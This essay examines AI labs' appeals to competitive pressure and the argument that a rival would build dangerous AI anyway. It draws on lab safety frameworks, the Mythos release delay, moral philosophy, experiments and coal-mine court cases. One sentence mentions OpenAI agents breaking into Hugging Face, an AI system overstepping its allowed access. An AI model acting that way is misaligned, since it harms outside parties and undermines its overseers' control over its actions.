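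Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does best by racing when its rivals are careful, but Anthropic says it will be careful too. Its promise to delay when ahead resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader be safer. So Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay when rivals are close and at least one of them is careless.

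But the conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its competitors, including any secretive ones, and admits it will often lack enough information. Under this policy, a lab could sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race for years because it never became sure enough about the others.

### OpenAI's right to adjust its safeguards

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

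The argument for relaxing safeguards is that they prevent less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already explains how to build a weapon, blocking the same answer in ChatGPT will stop fewer attackers. This version of the replacement argument can justify a small adjustment, but a second unguarded model can still do harm, for example by reaching people who never used the first or by answering questions that the first got wrong.

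OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up.

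The last condition lets OpenAI lower its precautions most of the way to a careless rival's level, but not below it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race becomes dangerous because teams cut their precautions little by little to overtake one another. If every lab obeyed OpenAI's rule, none would start a race to the bottom. But one lab that ignored it could still lead the others to cut their precautions, and the least careful company would then determine how careful the rest had to be.

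OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's new policy in that OpenAI can't use it until a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because of what rivals might do. But the clause is looser in that OpenAI could in principle use it to lower protections against biological and chemical dangers, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's framework is still in force, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate document on legal requirements in May.

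The clause shows that OpenAI planned for its rivals' conduct to affect how safe its own models have to be. But it only permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard, and isn't evidence that competition has forced the company to do so.

### What it cost to hold back Mythos

The best test of the claim is a case where a lab held back a valuable model while its rivals kept going. Anthropic did this in early 2026 with Mythos, a class of models unusually good at hacking. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that giving the models to anyone with a credit card would have exposed unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software to attackers. Anthropic instead gave the models to a small group of partners working on cyber defense, so that the partners could fix the flaws first.

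Amodei says Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in October, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had listed nine things that cast doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety. One was the dropped promise to pause, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. He replied with nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes them:

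- Delaying Mythos
- Very strict filters on biological questions
- Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law
- A policy essay
- A clash with the US Department of War
- Support for controls on technology exports
- Refusing to sell to companies based in China
- Publishing extensive reports on its models
- Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Most of these decisions show that Anthropic was willing to give up money or political favor, but only a few involve limiting what a model can do or who can use it. The biological filters are one example, and Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the filters' strictness as a selling point against Anthropic. The Mythos delay is the only decision listed that clearly kept a finished model from most customers for months.

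Amodei's estimate of its cost needs some caution, because he was defending his company and had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Anthropic would also have faced part of that cost anyway, since releasing the models without good safeguards could have led to disastrous attacks, lawsuits and government action. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

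Even if Amodei's estimate is right, the delay did not ruin Anthropic. The company was still at the frontier in the autumn, and its shares began trading in November. At least one lab could therefore withstand a four-month delay in selling its best model. The delay also gave defenders months to repair software, though this protection was temporary. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

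Two features of the case make it hard to generalize. Anthropic had a lead, and Armstrong and colleagues would expect a lab to give up the least by holding back when it is ahead. Anthropic also held back a release, which costs sales but does not stop its researchers from working on the next model. A lab that is already behind, or that stops training altogether, would give up more.

### How long a lab can afford to wait

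Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He writes that it wanted better security for the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei also argues in his essay that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

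This answers one objection to earlier pauses, that labs stop only when an accident forces them to, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic announced all this less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when it might have been especially eager to reassure investors about its growth.

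Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. The company can make one such delay, and perhaps two or three, without falling behind. It could not expect to keep its place if it stopped for two years, unless its rivals stopped too.

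Whether that helps the executives' case depends on how much time safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is nearly that long, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary. If they are right, a lab acting alone can delay long enough to fix particular problems, such as weak monitoring or poor security, but not long enough to make superintelligence safe. Competition would then be a fairly good reason for executives to refuse to stop for years, but a poor reason to refuse a few more weeks of tests.

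Fudan University describes a similar argument from an Anthropic report, which held that a pause by one lab alone would accomplish much less than a pause that labs in several countries observed together. A pause by one lab may still be worth a lot if it is short and the lab can fix the problem by itself. The two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring were not asking their company to stop competing.

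Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That makes stopping an option Anthropic has considered and rejected. Its leaders therefore have to defend their judgment that the danger is small enough to continue, and they can't do so just by pointing to their rivals.

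## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

The replacement argument is that if another company would build the same system a few months later, a lab that slows down might give up its lead without protecting anybody. The argument doesn't depend on how much the lab would lose, so even a lab that would lose nothing by refusing to build the system can use it.

### The steps of the argument

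Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If our lab does not build powerful AI, another lab will.
2. The other lab's AI will arrive about as soon and be at least as dangerous.
3. So our refusing would make nobody safer.
4. It isn't wrong to build something dangerous if refusing would make nobody safer.
5. So it isn't wrong for our lab to build powerful AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are predictions, but step 4 is a moral claim, which people who use the argument usually leave out because it seems obvious. But suppose a thief takes an unlocked bicycle that somebody else would certainly have stolen by morning. The owner is no worse off than she would have been, yet few people would say the thief did nothing wrong.

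Sam Altman made a version of the argument about six months before OpenAI was founded. On May 25, 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which came out in the litigation between the two men. Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation," according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

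In his email, Altman claims both that AI is inevitable and that it matters who builds it first. These claims are compatible, but the second is a reason to build only if the new lab would do better than Google, and in the passage about Google, Altman doesn't explain why it would. He was also deciding whether to add a competitor, so he needed to know how Google would react to a new lab as well as what it would do without one.

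### Three things the argument can mean

"Someone else will do it" can mean any of the following:

- **Refusing changes nothing.** A rival builds the same thing at the same time. Musk came close to this in June 2025, when he said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the companion website to a book that warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes his remarks.
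- **Refusing only delays the outcome.** A rival builds the same thing later.
- **Refusing hands the work to someone worse.** A rival builds it with less care or for worse purposes. Altman's remark about Google is of this kind, and so is Anthropic's warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

If refusing to build changes nothing, building does no extra harm, but it does no good either. If refusing delays the technology, it does some good, and the lab has to argue that the delay is too short or has too many drawbacks to be worth it. Only the claim that someone worse would build it gives a lab a positive reason to build, and the lab then has to show that it is safer than the company that would replace it.

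If a lab justifies staying in the race by saying it is more careful than its rivals, it assumes that it matters who builds AI and how. It can't consistently respond to criticism of a rushed safety test by saying that its own conduct makes no difference.

The rival in the argument can change too. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes AI researchers who say they have to build superintelligence because otherwise China would do it first, which would be worse. The website points out that people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began, and Altman's email names Google. Chinese labs are much stronger now than in 2015, so the change doesn't prove that anyone is insincere. But if people keep the conclusion while replacing the reason for it, the reason may not be what motivated them.

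### A worked example

Suppose a lab is about to build a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the lab refuses, a rival may build a similar system instead, or nobody may, perhaps because governments step in first. The risk of catastrophe is then the chance that a rival builds the system multiplied by the chance that the rival's system causes one. The numbers in this example are invented.

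| If the lab refuses | Chance a rival builds it | Risk from the rival's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement is certain, and the rival is equally careful | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Replacement is likely, and the rival is equally careful | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Replacement is likely, and the rival is less careful | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| The less careful rival needs an extra year, which makes its system safer | 80% | 12% | 9.6% |

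Refusing changes nothing only if replacement is certain and the rival is exactly as careful. If replacement is likely but not certain, refusing cuts the risk from 10% to 8%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that reduction saves 160 million lives on average.

The result reverses if the rival is less careful and its system carries a 15% risk. The overall risk is then 12% if the lab refuses, so the lab makes the world safer by building. But suppose refusing also delays the system by a year, and safety researchers use that year to cut the rival's risk by a fifth, to 12%. The overall risk if the lab refuses then falls to 9.6%, and refusing is slightly safer again.

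Suppose a lab that declines to build has an 80% chance of being replaced by a rival, and declining causes no useful delay. Building is then the safer choice only if the rival would be more than 1.25 times as dangerous. If the chance is 50%, the rival would have to be more than twice as dangerous. A lab that says it must build because others would be worse should therefore have some idea of both how likely it is to be replaced and how much more dangerous its replacement would be.

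The example leaves out what people lose by waiting. If powerful AI would cure diseases, some patients will die during a year's delay, and more will if nobody ever builds it. These deaths could easily outweigh a difference in risk as small as 0.4 percentage points, at least for someone who expects the cures to arrive quickly.

### When refusing still matters

The replacement argument assumes that dangerous AI will be built once, by one lab or another, but several labs may each build a dangerous system. Suppose five labs do so, and each system independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 22.6%. If one lab drops out and the other four carry on as before, the chance falls to about 18.5%, because the lab that left no longer adds its own risk.

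Dropping out can also change what the other labs do. The lab's engineers might take jobs at a rival and speed it up, or the remaining labs might race harder against one another. But a famous company that stops and explains why might persuade a government to act. Whether another lab takes its place therefore depends partly on how it leaves, and a lab may be easier to replace if it leaves without publicly explaining why.

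Even a temporary refusal can help a lot if people use the time. Anthropic only delayed the danger by holding back Mythos, but the delay gave defenders time to repair software.

How much a refusal delays the work also depends on who refuses. An ordinary engineer who turns down a job at OpenAI may delay its work by a few days, since the company can hire the next applicant. If OpenAI closed, replacing it would take far longer. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes how a worried researcher might reason that OpenAI will go ahead without them, and that if OpenAI shut down, Google would go ahead. An American official can add that if Google stopped, China would go ahead. Each could be right, but if they all refused, nobody would build the system.

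### Williams and the chemist

Even when refusing would make the outcome worse, the person who refuses might not be to blame for the difference. Bernard Williams argued along these lines in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), his criticism of the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who can't find work. His wife's job supports the family, which puts a strain on her and their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will go on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to a man without scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

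A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks many people would doubt that this is the right answer. He objects that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, whereas he thinks each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments central to his life. Williams argues that if George has to drop it whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, he loses his integrity.

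On this view, who is to blame is a separate question from which outcome is worse. If George declines and the other man develops a terrible weapon, the other man is mainly to blame. If George accepts and develops a less terrible one, he is responsible for it, whatever the other man would have done. His need to support his children might partly excuse him, but most lab executives can't claim the same need.

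Williams's argument mainly supports people who refuse. It gives George a reason to stay out even when joining would do some good, whereas a lab wants the replacement argument to justify taking part. But Williams didn't think people should always refuse to do harm themselves. In a companion story, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, though he denied that this was obvious.

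An executive who believes his lab is preventing a catastrophe could say he is more like Jim than George. The comparison is fair if the belief is well founded. But Jim can see the prisoners and knows what will happen if he refuses. The executive relies on a forecast of what his rivals will do, and he gets rich and famous if he accepts it.

### Glover and the stolen beans

Jonathan Glover examined the argument directly in a 1975 article, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He cared more about consequences than Williams did. He discussed a line from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world but not through me, and was wary of making it an absolute rule, because someone who thinks only of his own part in an evil may let others suffer for it. Glover argued instead that people are too quick to conclude that their acts make no difference.

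In his best-known example, a hundred hungry bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself he has harmed no one.

Glover answers that when it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred villagers therefore does as much harm as one who steals a villager's whole lunch. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who makes a model train slightly faster. If a hundred such improvements together bring a dangerous system forward by a hundred days, each brings it forward by a day on average, though nobody would notice any single improvement's effect.

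The bandit example doesn't address replacement, however, because each bandit really does remove some food. Suppose instead that a second bandit will take any bean the first one leaves. The first bandit's restraint then saves nothing, and someone who judges acts purely by their consequences has to look for other effects. Glover points out that there often are some, because one person's act can encourage others to do the same, and their acts can encourage still more people. He calls this a spiral. A lab that speeds up may therefore cause its rivals to do what it predicted they would.

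If there are no such effects and replacement is certain, the outcome alone gives no reason to refuse. On this approach, the facts about replacement largely determine whether building was wrong. But blame also depends on what the lab's leaders did to establish those facts. If they assumed replacement was certain because the assumption suited them, they are at fault for making it, even if it turns out to be true.

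### Parfit and harm that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so if making no difference were a good defense, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concludes that the defense fails. He argues that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference on its own.

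He also explains whose acts belong in the set. The group that does the harm is the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. In the shooting, this group is the two shooters. A passerby who didn't shoot is not in it, even if he disliked the victim.

There is a strong reply to researchers and companies who each justify their work by saying that others would do it anyway. If three labs are each building a system that would cause the same catastrophe, they can prevent it, but only if all three stop. Each lab may therefore be wrong to contribute, even though it is right that the other two would have carried on.

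Parfit's principle fits less well when only one lab is building and a second would start only if the first stopped. The second lab is then like somebody who would have fired but never did. The first lab alone caused the harm, so it can't share the blame with a company that has done nothing yet. The leading labs are all building already, so their position is closer to that of the two shooters.

A lab can accept the principle and still argue that it is replacing someone worse, because it is then claiming that its participation makes a difference. The principle also concerns which acts are wrong, not how much blame people deserve for them. Leaders who had pleaded with other labs to stop would deserve less blame than leaders who had never asked, even if both groups built the same system.

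### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think somebody else would do the same thing. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants €10 to let the researchers kill a mouse. The mice were healthy surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would have killed if the experiment had not taken place. If a participant turned down the money, the researchers paid for the mouse to live out its life.

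About 46% of people who decided alone agreed to have a mouse killed for €10. Other participants traded in pairs, with a buyer and a seller bargaining over how to split €20. If they made a deal, the mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

The jump from 46% to 72% can't be due to replacement, because a seller in a pair could save the mouse by refusing. Only the larger market let a refused buyer go to another seller, whose mouse would then die instead, and it added just four percentage points. The jump may not be due to markets either, because the traders had played repeatedly while the people deciding alone had chosen once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, but they also ran additional versions of the experiment and found that the repetition caused the jump.

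Falk, Neuber and Szech tested replacement more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). People in groups of eight decided at the same time whether to accept money to have eight mice killed, and all the mice died if even one person agreed. People were significantly more likely to agree in these groups than when deciding alone about one mouse. The researchers also asked participants how likely their own choice was to be decisive, and concluded that these beliefs were a main cause of the difference. They found the same pattern in a second experiment about money for charity.

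The participants had a point. Suppose each of the other seven has a 46% chance of agreeing, the rate among people who decided alone in the earlier study. The chance that all seven refuse is then about 1.3%, so one person's refusal, which would save eight mice in that case, saves about a tenth of a mouse on average. Someone who would give up €10 to save one mouse could reasonably keep the money here. But if all eight people reason this way, they will kill every mouse, when they could have saved them all by refusing together.

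In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir ran experiments in which people could profit from a selfish act that a competitor might carry out if they declined. They reported that a clear social norm against the act may limit the effect of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. An earlier version (2017) stated more definitely that people did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no norm and someone else could do the same.

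Norms don't always hold, though. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a description of a related experiment, cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues of markets in which people could trade many units. In those markets, the thought that someone else would trade anyway explained a complete collapse of moral standards, including compliance with norms. The AI industry may be more like these markets than like a single bargain over a mouse, because a lab repeatedly decides whether to release a model that a competitor could also offer.

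These experiments suggest that feeling replaceable can make people more willing to do harm, so some lab employees have probably taken part in work they would otherwise have refused. The experiments can't show that those employees were right to take part. If most people would give in to a temptation, it may be unfair to blame one person very harshly for giving in, but that only supports a partial excuse. The participants also worked under rules that the researchers had fixed, whereas executives estimate for themselves how replaceable they are and have a strong motive to make the estimate high.

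### Coal mines and market substitution

Mining companies also use the replacement argument in court. They say that if one mine doesn't open, another will supply the same coal, so refusing permission won't reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Lawyers call this market substitution, and its critics call it the drug dealer's defense. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, Australian courts and the federal government had accepted versions of it in many cases before 2019.

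Gloucester Resources wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years at Rocky Hill, in New South Wales. Most of it was coking coal, which steelmakers use. The company's expert argued that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The expert said emissions would then be at least as high, and perhaps higher because those countries might have weaker environmental rules.

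Brian Preston, chief judge of the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019), rejected the argument. He found no certainty that new foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill, since that would depend on prices and other coal supplies, and the company had not shown what those would be. India was already taxing coal and tightening its pollution rules. If Australia refused a mine partly because of climate change, poorer countries might also follow its example instead of opening mines to replace it, much as Glover's spirals would predict.

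Preston also cited a 2017 ruling by a US appeals court, which had called the assumption of perfect substitution irrational because it contradicted supply and demand. When a mine stays closed, less coal is for sale and the price tends to rise, so buyers use somewhat less. Other mines may replace much of the missing coal, but probably not all of it.

These points challenge the predictions in the replacement argument, and Preston rejected its moral premise as well. If a mine would do unacceptable harm, he wrote, that harm is unacceptable "regardless of where it is caused", even if some other, hypothetical mine might do it too.

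Preston's moral point is persuasive against a lab that says its refusal would change nothing. It is weaker against a lab that says it is keeping out someone worse, because that lab doesn't accept that its work is harmful on balance. Preston also stressed that the alternative mine was uncertain, so it is not entirely clear what he would have said if replacement had been guaranteed.

Preston accepted that other Australian mines, either operating or already approved, could meet the demand for coking coal. This helped him answer the claims that steelmakers needed Rocky Hill and that mining would move abroad. But if those mines would supply the same steelmakers, their coal would replace much of Rocky Hill's, and refusing the mine would prevent less than its full emissions. His moral objection still stands, but this weakens his finding that refusal would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions.

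The judge wrote that the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were enough by themselves to refuse it, and its emissions were not his main reason. Gloucester Resources dropped its plan to appeal, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. The state's planning commission used similar reasoning later in 2019, when it refused another large mine at Bylong.

### How later cases treated the defense

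Queensland's Land Court had for a decade accepted the market substitution argument, that if a mine were blocked, other coal would take its place. Its president, Fleur Kingham, said in a 2018 speech that this was a question of fact, so new evidence could change the answer. In 2022 she recommended against a mine whose coal would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Environmental Law Australia quotes her finding that the evidence did not show that people would burn the same amount of coal with or without the mine. She did not claim that there would be no substitution, but said she couldn't determine how much other coal the mine would displace. The state refused the mine's environmental permit the following year.

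In 2024, England's High Court quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in Cumbria. The developer said its coal would replace American coal, so total emissions would not rise. Justice Holgate held that the developer had to provide evidence for this, and noted that its market expert had never claimed the replacement would be perfect. By the developer's later figures, emissions would rise unless at least 91.5% of the new coal replaced American coal. According to Capital Law's *Climate change at the forefront*, the court also found that the government had failed to consider how approving the mine might harm Britain's climate diplomacy.

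Holgate separated two effects that the developer had conflated. Mining the Whitehaven coal would inevitably lead to its being burned, but the developer had to prove that mining it would also keep American coal in the ground before subtracting that benefit from the harm. A lab that builds a dangerous system to keep out a worse one is in a similar position. It is certainly responsible for the danger from its own system, but the danger it prevents depends on a prediction about what someone else would do.

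The English and Australian judges in these cases expected the company that wanted to go ahead to support its claim that another mine would replace its own. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. If people treated AI labs like these mining companies, an executive who said that China or Google would build the same thing would also have to say how soon, how likely it was, and how much worse the result would be.

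Coal is an imperfect comparison, however. Each extra tonne adds a little to global warming, so closing a mine does some good even if other mines replace part of its output. With AI, a single system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a rival could cancel out most of the benefit of a lab's restraint. A rival can also serve millions of extra customers with a finished model much more easily than a mine can produce millions of extra tonnes. But it can't instantly train a better model, because advanced chips and skilled researchers are scarce. Rivals can therefore probably replace a model they already know how to make more easily than a more advanced one.

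Mining Weekly's *Australian court backs coal mine expansions in key climate case* reported that in 2023 Australia's Federal Court rejected a legal challenge to the federal government's authorization of two coal mining projects. One belonged to MACH Energy, whose Mount Pleasant mine in New South Wales later became the subject of the first climate case in the country's High Court. In October 2026, that court ruled 3–2 that the state's approval for expanding Mount Pleasant was invalid. *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026) explains that the planning commission had failed to consider conditions to reduce the emissions from burning the coal, which would occur mostly overseas and made up 98% of the project's total.

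Hilson (2026) notes in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation* that much of the ruling depends on very specific wording in the state's law, so it is not a general verdict on market substitution. Bulling (2026) reports in *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)* that all five judges also agreed that the commission had properly considered the mine's likely environmental effects. The commission's mistake was not asking what the company could do to reduce the emissions if the mine went ahead. Likewise, even if a lab is right that a rival would have built the same model, it still has to explain why it tested its own for only a week.

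## How labs add to the race they cite

The last claim labs make when they plead competitive pressure is that it came from outside. But such a lab may be struggling to keep up in a race it helped start, like a driver rushing to meet the one-hour delivery promise she painted on her own van.

Pressure that a lab creates can be hard to recognize, because it comes back through its rivals' responses. Suppose that whenever one of two labs moves its launch up, the other moves its launch up by half as much. Lab A decides to launch eight weeks earlier for the publicity. Lab B responds by moving its launch up four weeks, so A moves up another two, B another one, and so on. A ends up launching almost eleven weeks early. Its managers can truthfully say that the last two or three of those weeks were a response to B's plans, but B was only responding to A.

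AI labs have added to the pressure by founding new competitors, signing contracts they can pay for only if they grow quickly, lobbying over rules that would bind all of them, and arguing that China must not win.

### Founding another competitor

When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, Google led the field and had bought the British lab DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December, largely so that Google would not build powerful AI alone. Amodei and some colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to build the technology more carefully. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each group distrusted whoever was ahead and responded by starting another competitor.

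Adding competitors makes the race less safe in the models of Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. A careful new lab can offset this only by changing what the other labs do.

A lab's success also speeds up its rivals, because they learn from it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) give several examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

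Rivals can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. Anthropic did not consent to this, but its rivals could only copy what it had already built.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's strategy shifted toward leading. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to favor pushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026, so the account of the early years is secondhand, but Zarkesh could have seen the later change firsthand.

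No one can know how fast Google would have gone without these competitors. Other startups might have appeared, and better chips would have made AI more capable anyway. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that a new lab would change how the technology developed. If they take credit for the good their companies have done, they can't easily deny that their entry affected the race.

### Spending that requires growth

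The best public record of a lab's financial commitments is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with US regulators on October 26 so it could sell shares to the public. Other labs may have committed as much, but they have not had to publish the details.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times what it was a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage. Many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not anyone uses it. It told investors that it had to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

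EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that Anthropic put its total obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, in an amended filing on November 10. The yearly averages below are calculated from the article's figures.

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
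| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $381 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. This would not quite cover the first year's obligations, even if the company had no other costs. To cover the next three years' obligations, its revenue would have to grow by at least another 70%. It has recently grown faster than that, but it would also have to keep its customers, who can switch to a rival with a better model.

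In the earlier models of the race, a lab could persuade its rivals to relax by making it expensive for itself to speed up. These contracts, which rivals can read about in the filing, instead make it expensive for Anthropic to slow down.

Amodei has argued that Anthropic has limited choice about this. At a conference in December 2025, he said that the company must arrange computing power years before it knows how much it will earn. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand is low. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic wanted a lot of computing power, but Anthropic also spends heavily on staying ahead. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about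 four times the cost of serving its existing customers.

The commitments resemble NASA's promise of frequent flights, which its managers later experienced as a schedule they had to meet.

Anthropic still has room to maneuver, though. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough for almost two years of payments at the first year's rate. It also planned to raise up to $64 billion from its public offering. The founders hold a special share that lets them largely run the company, so they can't plausibly say that new shareholders would force them to hurry.

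Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had told investors that recursive self-improvement was its core plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. He took this to mean that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. The training delay it announced less than a month later shows it was willing to do more alone than he expected. Companies also tend to list every conceivable threat to their business in such investor filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

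### Lobbying over rules for everyone

A lab that fights a rule binding both itself and its rivals helps to preserve the competition that it cites.

OpenAI has faced this charge most directly. Bores accused it of working against mandatory outside audits, including in Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That may be useful, but a voluntary policy doesn't bind Google or Anthropic, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI would oppose mandatory audits, which would bind them. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, for example if it thinks the auditors would be incompetent, but OpenAI would need to say which kind of binding audit it would accept.

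Anthropic's record is more mixed. It supported California's SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have replaced a significant part of state AI safety law with national rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticizes that statement.

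- **Overriding state law.** Cimino said that Congress should do this only in return for a very strong national standard. Some members won't support a bill that doesn't limit regulation, so a bill that ignores them may never pass. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for outside evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.
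- **Blocking a dangerous model.** The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino said that courts should guard against abuse of such a power, but that the bar must not be so high that officials never use it. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also objects that the lab would choose the evaluator.
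- **Counting only very large harms.** Critics said that the level of risk at which the rules applied was too high. Cimino answered that Anthropic had copied it from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

A national law can ease competitive pressure better than a state law if it holds every American lab to a demanding standard. But a weak national law that replaces stronger state laws could increase the pressure, because it removes limits that each lab knew the others also had to follow. Cimino's explanation of the politics is reasonable, but Anthropic was writing a first draft and didn't yet have to concede so much.

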